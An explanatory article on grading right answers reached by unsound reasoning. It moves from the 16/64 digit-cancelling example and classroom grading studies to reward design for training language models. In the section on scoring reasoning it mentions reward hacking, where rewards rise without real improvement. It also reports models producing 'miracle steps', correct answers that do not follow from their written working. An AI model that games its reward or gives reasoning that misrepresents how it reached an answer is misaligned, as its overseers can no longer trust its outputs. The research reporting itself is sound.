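# How to Score Right Answers Reached by Wrong Reasoning, in Classrooms and in AI Training

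## What does it mean to be right for the wrong reasons, and what can a grader do about it?

A person can reach a correct answer by reasoning that does not support it. The standard example is a student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both 6s and writing 1/4. The answer is correct, because dividing both 16 and 64 by 16 gives 1/4, but crossing out digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. A grader has to decide how much credit to give this work, and how much to give good reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Teachers and examiners have long faced this problem. Engineers who train language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, now face it too, because they improve a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it towards those that score well.

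The flaw in the student's method shows when the numbers change. *When Wrong Answers Receive Top Grades* (Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft, 2011) applies it to two more fractions. Crossing out the 3s in 13/39 leaves 1/9, and crossing out the 5s in 25/75 leaves 2/7, but both original fractions equal 1/3.

A little algebra explains why 16/64 escapes. Let the top number have the digits $a$ and $b$, and the bottom number the digits $b$ and $c$. Crossing out $b$ gives the right value exactly when

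$$(10a + b)\,c = a\,(10b + c),$$

an equation that Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*, study for longer numbers and for other number bases. For 16/64 both sides come to 64. For 13/39 the left side is 117 and the right side 39. With digits from 1 to 9, and leaving aside trivial cases such as 33/33, there are 720 fractions of this form, and the shortcut works for four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Crossing out the last digit of both numbers, as in 25/75, works only if that digit is 0 or the two numbers are equal. Saha and colleagues also prove that in a prime base, such as base seven, the shortcut never works on a two-digit fraction outside the trivial cases. The success of the method on 16/64 is therefore an accident of writing numbers in tens.

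The accident does follow a pattern, however, since 166/664 and 1666/6664 also equal 1/4. A test that happened to use only fractions like these would give full marks to a student who cannot simplify fractions. A grader also can't count on noticing the mistake. In his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story by the writer Haim Shapira, who crossed out the 6s in 16/64 in front of a class of engineering students. For more than a minute and a half, nobody commented.

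### Four cases and five policies

A solution falls into one of four cases, depending on whether its final answer is correct and whether its reasoning is sound, meaning that every step the answer needs is valid and justified. A student who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by dividing both numbers by 16 has a correct answer and sound reasoning. The student who crosses out the 6s has produced a false positive, a correct final answer with unsound reasoning. A third student divides both numbers by 16 but takes 64 ÷ 16 to be 5 and writes 1/5. This work is sound but wrong, where "sound" describes the method and overlooks the slip, since a chain of fully valid steps cannot end in a wrong answer. A student who crosses out the 3s in 13/39 and writes 1/9 has a wrong answer and unsound reasoning.

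The grader sees only what the student wrote, so a bare "1/4" could come from either student. Even when the crossed-out 6s were visible, graders in Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft's survey gave marks ranging from zero to full credit. Much of that disagreement is about policy, and the main policies are easy to write as formulas. Let $C$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let $S$ be 1 if the reasoning is sound and 0 if not.

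| Policy | Formula | Right answer, sound | Right answer, unsound | Wrong answer, sound method | Wrong answer, unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | $C$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Working only | $S$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gated | $C \times S$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive partial credit | $0.5C + 0.5S$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Penalty for wrong answers | $C - 0.25(1 - C)$ | 1 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

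A blank scores 0 under all five. The weights of one half are only an illustration. A quarter is the deduction that makes a blind guess among five options score 0 on average.

The policies differ in how much credit they give for sound reasoning. Answer-only scoring gives none. The gated policy gives a full mark for sound reasoning if the answer is right and nothing if the answer is wrong, so a student who slips on the last line gets the same score as one who had no idea. Additive partial credit gives half a mark for sound reasoning whether or not the answer is right, but it also gives half a mark to every false positive. The penalty for wrong answers still leaves a false positive with full marks, because the score doesn't depend on the reasoning. It affects the decision whether to answer at all, by making a blank worth more than a wrong answer.

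Answer-only scoring does less harm than the table suggests if a test has many varied questions. A student who crosses out digits in fractions drawn at random from the 720 will be right about once in 180 tries. False positives matter most when a test has few questions or when the unsound method often gives the right answer.

### Two jobs for one grade

A grade measures what someone knows and also gives them a reason to work in one way rather than another. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, analyse this incentive with a model of a classroom in which a student's grade combines a test score and a homework score. The student can study, which raises both scores; cheat on the test, which raises only the test score; or copy homework answers from the internet, which raises only the homework score. In their numerical example, an hour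 of cheating or copying adds 3 points to the one score it affects, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each.

Suppose, beyond what their model specifies, that the test reflects knowledge more faithfully than the homework does, at least until students react to the grading scheme. A teacher who only wanted to measure knowledge would then put all the weight on the test. Once students know this, an hour of cheating on the test brings 3 points and an hour of study brings 2. A student who cares only about the grade will cheat, and the test score will stop reflecting knowledge. If the two scores count equally, an hour of study brings 2 points, while an hour of cheating on the test or copying homework brings 1.5. Homework is the worse measure, yet including it makes study the best use of the student's time. When points rise in proportion to hours, study remains the best use for any test weight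 between one third and two thirds.

Studying is the student's best choice here because it raises both scores at once, although it is the slower way to raise either. Marks for working reward sound reasoning in the same way, because it tends to raise both the answer mark and the working mark, whereas a lucky guess raises only the first and impressive-looking padding only the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule under which better scores never lower the grade can induce the wanted effort, a simple weighted sum can too, which is some support for additive partial credit. They also prove a limit, which in this example means that no such rule could make the student only study if cheating and copying brought more than 4 points an hour. Their model assumes that the teacher knows all these rates and that the student calculates perfectly.

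### How a reward trains a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on the text so far. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities. A scoring procedure gives each of the model's answers a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Unlike a student, who hears the grading rule and decides how to respond, the model doesn't need to be told the rule. The kinds of answers that score well become more frequent, whether or not anything in the model represents why they score well.

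The reward can come from a reward model, a second model trained to score the first one's outputs. Its makers usually collect pairs of outputs, ask people which output in each pair they prefer, and train the reward model to give scores that predict those choices. In the usual formula, the predicted probability that people prefer output 1 to output 2 is $1/(1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. If the scores are 3.0 and 1.2, that probability is about 86%.

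For some tasks a program can check the result, by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for training on such tasks. A checking function replaces the reward model and gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. RLVR is attractive because these checks are reliable. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains its choice of RLVR by saying that every training question had an unambiguous automatic check, which removed the need for a reward model whose errors could outweigh the training signal.

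Much of this training uses an algorithm named GRPO, for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ answers (64 in their experiments), and the scoring procedure gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each answer then receives an advantage $A_i$, the distance of its reward from the group's average $\mu$ in units of the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

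$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, with limits on how far a single update can move the model. An older algorithm, PPO, needed another large network to predict the expected reward. Dropping that network roughly halves the memory and computation, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). Bista (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that comparing answers within a group also accounts for difficulty, since a reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard theorem and poor on easy arithmetic.

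To apply this formula to the payoff table, suppose a model samples four answers to the 16/64 question, one for each case. Answer-only scoring gives them rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The false positive gets the same advantage as the sound solution. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage, so training makes crossing out the 6s more likely, along with the final "1/4". Gated scoring gives +1.73 to the sound solution and −0.58 to each of the other three, including the one with only a slip. Additive scoring gives +1.41 to the sound solution, 0 to both the false positive and the answer with only a slip, and −1.41 to the remaining answer.

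With the penalty, the rewards of 1, 1, −0.25 and −0.25 become +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as without it, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation cancel the penalty out. A penalty can change the direction of training only if some answers in the group are blanks or "I don't know". Some variants of GRPO, including the one in *Aryabhata 2* (2026), leave out the division, so the penalty would make each push a quarter larger without changing its direction.

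If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Verma (2026) calls this "advantage collapse" and gives it a chapter in *What Broke & Why*. So when a model already gets a question right every time, sometimes by sound reasoning and sometimes by luck, answer-only scoring doesn't teach it to favour the sound solutions.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the quality of the reasoning steps. A trained model may score the steps one by one, or a grader may check them against a written list of criteria. In Shao and colleagues' step-by-step version, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it, so training can encourage or discourage different parts of a solution by different amounts.

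All the policies in the table that give weight to something besides the answer resemble methods used in current training, though the second factor is often cruder than soundness. *AudioRSI* (2026), on models that reason about sound recordings, describes the usual reward in its field as one point for a correct answer plus a small bonus for valid formatting, so that a lucky guess earns as much as careful analysis. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), on chess, describes the additive approach of giving some points for a legal move and more for an accurate one. *Aryabhata 2* multiplies an accuracy score by a format score, which works like a gated reward based on formatting instead of soundness. However, scoring the reasoning also has risks. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that step scores can favour fluent reasoning that still ends in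 a wrong answer, and that training on them directly can lead to reward hacking, where the reward rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure.

Measuring and motivating can also conflict when no cheating is involved. Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model far more slowly than a much less accurate one. Accuracy depends on the order of the scores and ignores the gaps between them. A reward model that scores a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.50 ranks them correctly, but so small a gap gives the training algorithm almost no signal. The paper's lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in rewards, so a thousandfold drop in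 variance raises the bound tenfold. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, an imperfect substitute for the true reward could train the model better than the true reward itself if it spread the scores more widely.

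## How often do right answers hide wrong reasoning?

A pupil can do well in mathematics without anyone noticing that he misunderstands it. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes Benny, a twelve-year-old whose teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. Since second grade he had used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a programme in which children worked alone through printed exercises and needed at least 80% on a test to move on. An aide checked his answers against a key and returned the work directly to him, so his teacher heard about a difficulty only if he raised it.

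Erlwanger interviewed Benny and found that he used his own rules. To turn a fraction into a decimal, he added the top and bottom numbers and put in a decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2, and 4/11 and 11/4 both became 1.5. When he calculated with decimals, he gave the answer as many decimal places as the starting numbers had in total. This works for multiplication, and he correctly got 3.2 for 8 × 0.4, but he also did it for addition and got 0.07 for 0.3 + 0.4. He would have earned full marks on a page of multiplication exercises without revealing his misunderstanding.

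Many of Benny's rules gave wrong answers, so luck alone can't explain his progress. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. The answer key also made things worse because it listed only one answer per question, so the aide marked Benny wrong if he wrote 2/4 where the key had 1/2. He correctly concluded that answers can look different and still be equal, but he applied this to answers that weren't equal. He believed that 2 + 0.8 was 1.0, that 2 + 8/10 was 2 8/10, and that these were two forms of the same answer, regardless of the key. Erlwanger visited twice a week for eight weeks and tried to reteach him decimals and fractions. Five weeks later, Benny could convert 29/10 to 2.9, but he still gave 0.07 for 0.3 + 0.4.

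### False positives among students

One pupil can't show how common the problem is. Researchers who want a rate have to look at the reasoning of many students, and they also have to choose what the rate is a percentage of. Suppose 100 students answer a question and 60 get it right, 15 of them by unsound reasoning. Of the 40 who get it wrong, 30 reasoned unsoundly. With $C$ and $S$ again standing for a correct answer and sound reasoning, the same 15 false positives are

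- 15% of all students, or $P(C=1, S=0)$
- 25% of the right answers, or $P(S=0 \mid C=1)$
- 33% of the students who reasoned unsoundly, or $P(C=1 \mid S=0)$.

A grader looking at a right answer wants to know the 25%. Published studies use all three.

A two-tier test asks for an answer and then for the reason behind it, usually from a list. The second question also makes guessing less likely to succeed. A student who picks at random has a 25% chance of getting one four-option question right and about a 6% chance of getting two right (Heredia, Xu and Lewis, 2011, *The application and evaluation of a two-concept diagnostic instrument*).

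Versteeg, Wijnen-Meijer and Steendijk (2019), in *Informing the uninformed*, gave 81 biomedical students four two-tier questions about the heart and circulation, each asking for an answer and a reason. One asked whether a red blood cell takes less time to pass through the lungs' circulation than through the rest of the body's. It does, because the same flow passes through both and the lungs' vessels hold less blood. About 76% of the students answered yes, but only 29% also picked the right reason. Some of the wrong reasons were true but didn't explain the answer, such as that the lungs' vessels offer less resistance. Across all four questions, the average score was 3.07 out of 4 for the answers alone and 1.57 when the reason had to be right too, so about half of the right answers came without the right explanation.

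However, the first part of each question was yes or no, so a student who knew nothing would get about half of those right by guessing. Versteeg and colleagues therefore also give scores adjusted for guessing. On a question about heart failure, the adjusted scores are still far apart, at 83% for the answer alone and 49% for the answer and reason together. On a question about the pressure the heart pumps against, they are 41% and 40%, so guessing could account for nearly all the false positives there. Across all four questions, the adjustment removes a little under half of the gap. It assumes that students who don't know the answer choose at random, which is doubtful when the wrong options are plausible.

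False positives were less common on a test about simple electric circuits that Peşman and Eryılmaz gave to 124 high-school students (*Development of a three-tier test to assess misconceptions about simple electric circuits*, 2010). False positives were estimated at about 17%, and wrong answers with the right reason at about 11%.

The rate can also vary greatly between questions on one test. The Force Concept Inventory is a widely used physics test with 30 five-option questions, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions about motion. In question 16, a car pushes a truck at constant speed, and students compare the forces the two vehicles exert on each other. These forces are equal by Newton's third law, whether or not the vehicles are speeding up. In interviews, some students chose the right option because they thought that forces must balance when the speed is constant, a rule that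 applies only to the combined forces on a single object.

Yasuda, Mae and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, added subquestions to measure how often right answers hide wrong reasoning. In question 7, for example, a ball swings in a circle on a string, and students choose the path it takes after the string breaks. Separate subquestions tested whether they knew the direction of the force on the ball and of its velocity just after the break. If a student chose the right path but missed either subquestion, the researchers counted a false positive.

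Valid responses came from 1,110 students at four Japanese universities. Among students who scored 15 out of 30, false positives came to 57% on question 6, 62% on question 7 and 55% on question 16. The figure was 11% on question 5, where interviews had found no clearly wrong reasoning behind right answers. These percentages include students who got the question wrong, so more than half of the right answers to questions 6, 7 and 16 must have been false positives. On average, about 1.9 of these students' 15 points came from false positives on the four questions.

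Yasuda and colleagues chose three of the four questions because interviews had already cast doubt on them, so the high rates can't be generalized to the rest of the test. The subquestions can also misclassify students. A student who understands the physics but slips on a subquestion counts as a false positive, and one who gets the subquestions right by luck counts as having reasoned correctly.

An earlier survey of 524 students suggests that teaching can make false positives more common (Yasuda and Taniguchi, 2017, *Validating the Force Concept Inventory with Sub-Questions*). It measured how often students who had missed at least one subquestion still got the main question right. Blind guessing would give 20%.

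| Question | Had not studied the topic | Had studied the topic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 8% |
| 6 | 58% | 65% |
| 7 | 35% | 61% |
| 16 | 13% | 52% |

The jump on question 16 makes sense if students can misapply the idea that forces balance at constant speed only after they have heard it. A half-understood lesson can therefore raise the score on a question without teaching what the question is meant to test. However, the two columns describe different students, who may have differed in other ways, and the small rise on question 6 is barely outside the survey's margin of error.

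### Wrong steps in a model's right answers

Researchers can read a language model's working directly, although the written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge every step of 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems, all written by Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. Their published counts cover 997 of the solutions.

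| | Every step correct | At least one wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 194 | 194 |
| **Wrong answer** | 18 | 591 |

Half of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. These flawed solutions had about five steps on average, of which fewer than two were wrong. Across all solutions with right answers, 350 of the 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct. So a right final answer is decent evidence that any single step is correct, but not that the whole solution is free of mistakes.

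The table's categories differ slightly from the four cases in the fractions example, where a student who divided 64 by 16 and got 5 had a sound method but a wrong answer. Xie and colleagues would count that student among the 591 wrong answers with a wrong step, because the division is a wrong step. The 591 therefore include both good methods with one slip and solutions that took the wrong approach from the start. The 18 wrong answers with no wrong step are odd, since valid steps can't lead to a wrong answer. The judge may have missed an error, the solution may have stopped too early, or the reference answer may have been wrong.

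The count of 194 flawed right answers has a similar weakness, because a wrong step can be anything from a misplaced sign in a side remark to a fallacy that the whole argument depends on. Judging how serious the problem is requires examining the errors.

### Six ways to be right by accident

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted such errors into six kinds in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters using a reward for the final answer only, then collected four of its solutions to each of 170 problems, most from mathematics competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the categories. Four annotators with university training in mathematics then checked the solutions by hand and could add categories.

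| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralisation | The model tests $n = 1, 2, 3$ and declares a rule true for every $n$, and the rule happens to hold | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | The model finds $x = -5$ instead of $5$, but the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | 15 |
| Neglected operational preconditions | The model divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ is not zero, and it isn't | 34 |
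| Unverified assumptions | The model assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which is true but needs a proof | 18 |
| Numerical coincidence | The model crosses out the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle steps | The model's equation gives $x = -827$, and the next line has the correct $x = 73$ | 21 |

Teachers would treat these errors differently. Neglected preconditions, the largest group, often need only one more line, such as a remark that $x$ can't be zero. In numerical coincidences and miracle steps, about a third of the total, the working gives no reason to believe the answer. Overgeneralisation and unverified assumptions fall somewhere in between. A contestant who only has to submit a number can sensibly test a few cases, spot the pattern and move on, but the same working would fail as a proof.

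Two solutions to the same problem show how broad the label "false positive" can be. In the problem, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2 and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. In one solution, the model worked backwards but counted each move as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer because two rounds return any point to where it was, so undoing two gives the same result as undoing six. The model never noticed this. In the other solution, the model proved that two rounds cancel out, correctly concluded that the point started at (−7, −1), and then made an arithmetic slip while checking its work. Mang and colleagues found an error in both solutions. The reasoning is unsound only in the first, because the answer in the second did not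 depend on the check.

With the wider meaning, the annotators judged 152 of the model's 403 right answers (38%) to be false positives. The share depends heavily on how hard the problems are. Mang and colleagues break the human judgements down by benchmark (a standard set of test problems), pooling this model's solutions with those of a second version trained on rubric scores. False positives were 14% of right answers on MATH500, the easiest of the four benchmarks for these models. They were 41% on AIME 2024, 45% on AMC 2023 and 53% on OlympiadBench. These three consist of competition problems that a small model often fails, so lucky successes can make up a larger share of its right answers.

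The measured share of false positives also depends on who judges the solutions. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro assess the same 859 pooled right-answer solutions as the annotators. The annotators found 304 false positives (35%). Gemini flagged 295 of those, plus 93 of the 555 solutions the annotators had accepted, which raised the share to 45%. Xie and colleagues relied on a different automatic judge to find that half of right answers contain a wrong step. If that judge is similarly strict, the true share is lower.

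### How far answers run ahead of valid solutions

Repeated attempts widen the gap between right answers and valid solutions. Researchers often let a model try each problem $N$ times and report Pass@N, the share of problems it answers correctly at least once. Mang and colleagues also computed a stricter version, which requires at least one attempt with both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model trained on final answers scored 26.7% on the strict measure and about 58% on Pass@N, a difference of 31.2 points. Counting only right answers would therefore roughly double the number of problems the model appeared able to solve.

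Gemini's errors can make the strict figure too low or too high. It sometimes rejects a valid solution, but this has little effect when a problem has many valid solutions, because only one has to pass. It also accepts about 3% of unsound solutions, and over hundreds of attempts these errors add up. If a model reaches the right answer to a problem 50 times, always by unsound reasoning, there is about a 78% chance that Gemini accepts at least one of the 50, assuming its mistakes are independent. The true share of problems with a valid solution could therefore be even lower than 26.7%.

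### Answers without working

In a miracle step, a model writes the right number just after a derivation that does not lead to it. To investigate how this can happen, Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could produce the answer without a derivation. They made it output only a final answer and used beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations as the model writes, to collect 64 candidate answers for each problem. The correct answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of problems on which the model had produced a miracle step, and for 63% of problems with other kinds of false positive.

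Chance can't explain numbers this high. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. Easy problems don't explain them well either, because the model gets fewer than 20% of competition problems like these right on a single attempt, even when it writes out its working. Mang and colleagues think the model has partly memorised the answers, since questions and solutions from well-known competitions are likely to be in its training text. A model that has memorised an answer could give it even after a failed derivation.

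The evidence for memorisation is suggestive but not strong. Finding the right answer among 64 candidates is a weak test of whether a model has memorised it. For one problem with the answer 809, the candidates also included 807, 808 and 810, which looks as much like estimation as recall. The comparison between 83% and 63% is more useful than the overall range, because in both groups the model had reached the right answer at least once. However, the two groups of problems may differ in other ways. Mang and colleagues describe the link between miracle steps and memorisation as a correlation. Running the test on problems written after the model was trained would help separate recall from estimation.

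### False positives in stronger models

The false positives of a model with 4 billion parameters might simply reflect its weakness at mathematics. To see whether stronger models produce them too, Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Annotators then hand-checked one solution to each question from four leading models of 2025.

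| Model | Right answers | False positives among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

These rates come from questions where false positives are especially likely, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower. The samples are also small, and 4 out of 29 is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 32%. The rate for o4-mini may be high partly because it wrote so briefly that annotators sometimes struggled to tell a missing step from a wrong one.

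Most of the errors that Mang and colleagues describe are gaps in an argument. One question asks for the last digit of the sum of the 2023rd row in a triangle of numbers. Gemini and Claude computed the early rows, saw that the 21st gave the same digit as the first, and claimed without proof that the pattern repeats. Another question asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy an equation. Claude found one pair by trial, tried a few others that failed, and concluded that there was only one. In a geometry question, all the models overlooked that four points on a line could come in more than one order. A grader who saw only the final answers would have given full marks in each case.

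The table shows that larger models also produced false positives, and that the better models of the time could still reach a right answer while leaving out the hardest part of the argument. Its rates are not current, because the four models date from September 2025 or earlier and their successors are much stronger at mathematics.

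## How do teachers and examiners score such work?

Graders disagree about how much a right answer is worth even when they can see that the student's working is faulty. Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft asked 202 educators and scientists to give marks out of 5 to two imaginary students who had been told to simplify 16/64. The graders were attending workshops on assessment or judging a national student competition. Student A wrote only 1/4, and over 77% of the graders gave full marks. The others accepted that 1/4 was correct but wanted evidence of a valid method.

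Student B crossed out the 6s to get 1/4. Just over 20% of the graders gave this work no marks, 32% gave it all 5 marks, and the rest split almost evenly between 1, 2, 3 and 4. Whatever mark a grader chose, at least 65% of the others chose a different one.

Graders who gave no marks wrote that crossing out the 6s showed the student couldn't simplify fractions, and some added that the right answer was a coincidence. Many who gave full marks thought a right answer was enough. Others gave the student the benefit of the doubt, supposing he had divided properly but forgotten to draw the slashes through the whole of both numbers. A few argued that marking him down would be unfair, because Student A might also have crossed out the 6s without showing it.

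### Asking more than one question

The same graders then gave two students marks out of 15 for simplifying 16/64, 25/75 and 13/39. Student A got all three right without showing any working. Student B crossed out digits each time and got 1/4, 2/7 and 1/9. Almost 86% of the graders gave Student A all 15 marks, and a similar share gave Student B 5 or fewer.

The extra questions showed that Student B's method was wrong, but they may not have settled how many marks the lucky 1/4 deserved. A grader who counts only answers would give Student B 5 marks, and one who insists on sound reasoning would give 0, but both scores fall under "5 or fewer". With the extra questions, the disagreement affects a third of the total marks instead of all of them.

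If an unsound method gives the right answer on a share $p$ of possible questions, it gets all of $k$ independent questions right with probability $p^k$. A method that works half the time answers three questions correctly one time in eight. Asking several questions only helps if the method can fail on the ones chosen. Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft also point out that a test may have no room for repeated questions if each one is complex or the test covers a lot of material. For those tests they recommend a detailed rubric and training in how to use it.

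Their last comparison shows how easily graders change their standards. The graders marked the same six answers again, but this time the students had been told to simplify the fractions "and show all work". Nearly 80% of graders lowered Student A's mark, some by all 15 points. More than twice as many graders raised Student B's mark as lowered it, and almost 20% gave Student B a higher mark than Student A. Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft describe this as scoring three wrongs above three rights, although one of Student B's answers was right by luck.

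The graders had learned nothing new about either student's grasp of fractions, but some had also started to mark how well the students followed instructions. The same graders marked both versions in a row, so the new wording may have prompted them to change their marks. The effect might be smaller among graders who saw only one version.

Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft offer a sample rubric that distinguishes between the two. A right answer earns 5 marks if the student shows no working or shows understanding. If the working shows the same confusion in every question, three right answers earn 9 marks in total, two earn 6 and one earns 4. Student A would get 15 and Student B would get 4. Students can still earn marks by luck, however. A student who simplified 16/64, 19/95 and 26/65 by crossing out the shared digit would get 9 out of 15, or all 15 if they didn't show their working.

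### Who has to prove what?

Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004), in *Grading student problem solutions*, found a similar split among people who all taught the same kind of course. They interviewed 30 instructors of introductory university physics in Minnesota, picked at random from a pool of 107. Each instructor marked five solutions to an exam problem out of 10. Student D explained the reasoning in detail but made two mistakes that cancelled out. Student E wrote equations without explanation. Both reached the correct number, and every equation in Student E's solution also appeared in Student D's with at most trivial changes. Boxed comments pointed out the mistakes, so the instructors could not disagree merely because some had missed them.

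Twelve instructors gave Student D the higher mark, 13 gave it to Student E, and five scored the two equally. Grading differed more between individual instructors than between types of institution, such as community colleges and research universities.

To explain the split, Henderson and colleagues analysed the interviews with the six instructors from the research university. Most wanted to see reasoning so that they could tell whether a student understood. All six were reluctant to take marks off a solution that might be correct, and most tended to read correct thinking into a solution that didn't spell it out. One said Student E's solution "doesn't say anything wrong and it doesn't say anything stupid", and gave it full marks.

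These considerations conflict, and Henderson and colleagues suggest that instructors resolve this by deciding who bears the burden of proof. If the burden is on the instructor, the student keeps the marks unless the solution contains explicit evidence of a mistake. If it is on the student, they earn marks only for explicit evidence of correct knowledge and procedure.

| Instructor | Student D (reasoning with two mistakes) | Student E (no explanation) | Burden of proof |
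|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4 | On the student |
| 2 | 9.5 | 10 | On the instructor |
| 3 | 6.8 | 9.2 | On the instructor |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | On the instructor |
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 | On the instructor |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | On the instructor |

The burden of proof doesn't fully determine the marks. Instructors 3, 4 and 6 believed that Student E understood the physics, but they took off some marks because they required students to show their reasoning. Instructor 4 took off enough that Student D scored higher. The burden-of-proof explanation is also based on only six instructors at one university, and only one of them put the burden on the student. Henderson and colleagues inferred where each instructor put the burden from the same marks and comments that it is meant to explain. The evidence that the 30 instructors were split is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation of why.

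Almost all the instructors reported telling students to show their reasoning, yet 13 of the 30 (43%) gave more marks to the student who hadn't, and only 12 (40%) rewarded the explanation. If instructors have to find a mistake before they deduct marks, each line of working gives them another place where they might find one. Student D lost 2.5 marks with Instructor 5 because of the explanation. Students who compare marked papers could reasonably conclude that explaining is risky.

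That comparison covers only students who got the right answer. A student with a wrong answer usually needs to show some working to earn any marks, and students can't be sure during an exam that their answer is right. The incentive to hide working is therefore probably weaker than the two solutions suggest, and Henderson and colleagues did not measure how students responded. They recommend either consistently putting the burden of proof on students or giving a large part of the mark for the quality of the argument. Student D would then get partial credit and Student E very little. Henderson and colleagues add that students must know the criteria beforehand, see model solutions and have enough time to write out their reasoning.

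### Method marks and accuracy marks

Exam boards need many examiners to give the same work the same mark, so they set rules for much of the scoring. British boards divide the marks for a mathematics question into types. In its guidance on A-levels, the exams English students usually take at 18, Pearson Edexcel (2024) describes a method mark (M) as one for knowing a method and attempting to apply it. An accuracy mark (A) is for a correct result, but students can earn it only if they have earned the method mark it depends on. A third type, the B mark, is for a correct result whatever the method.

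With $C$ and $S$ again standing for a correct answer and sound reasoning, a question with one method mark and one accuracy mark has the score

$$S + C \times S.$$

Sound reasoning earns 2 marks with the right answer and 1 with a wrong one, while unsound reasoning earns 0 either way. This scheme combines working-only scoring with the gated policy. Like additive partial credit, it gives half marks to a student who uses a good method but slips, but it doesn't give half marks to a false positive.

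A question from the International Baccalaureate's *Mathematics* (2019), a set of specimen papers for a diploma that schools offer in many countries, shows how this works with five marks. The probability of event $A$ is 0.5, the probability of $B$ is 0.4, and the probability that at least one of them happens is 0.6. Students have to find the probability of $A$ given that $B$ happens. The sound solution finds the probability that both happen, 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.3, and divides it by 0.4 to get 0.75. Examiners give

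- M1 for attempting to use the addition rule
- A1 for putting the right numbers into it
- A1 for 0.3
- M1 for attempting to divide by the probability of $B$
- A1 for 0.75.

Suppose a student multiplies 0.5 by 0.6. No rule of probability justifies this, but the product is also 0.3. The table applies the scheme to this student and three others.

| Working | Answer | Marks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
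| 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.3, then 0.3 ÷ 0.4 | 0.75 | M1 A1 A1 M1 A1 | 5 |
| 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, then 0.3 ÷ 0.4 | 0.75 | M0 A0 A0 M1 A0 | 1 |
| 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, then 0.2 ÷ 0.4 | 0.5 | M1 A1 A0 M1 A0 | 3 |
| 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, then 0.2 ÷ 0.4 | 0.5 | M0 A0 A0 M1 A0 | 1 |

The false positive in the second row scores less than the wrong answer in the third, where the student used the right method but made a subtraction error. It loses its accuracy marks because the International Baccalaureate tells examiners they generally can't award an accuracy mark after refusing the method mark before it. It keeps one mark because dividing by 0.4 is a valid second step. Examiners still have to use some judgement, because the scheme awards the third mark for 0.3 "seen anywhere", and a lenient examiner might give it to the student in the second row.

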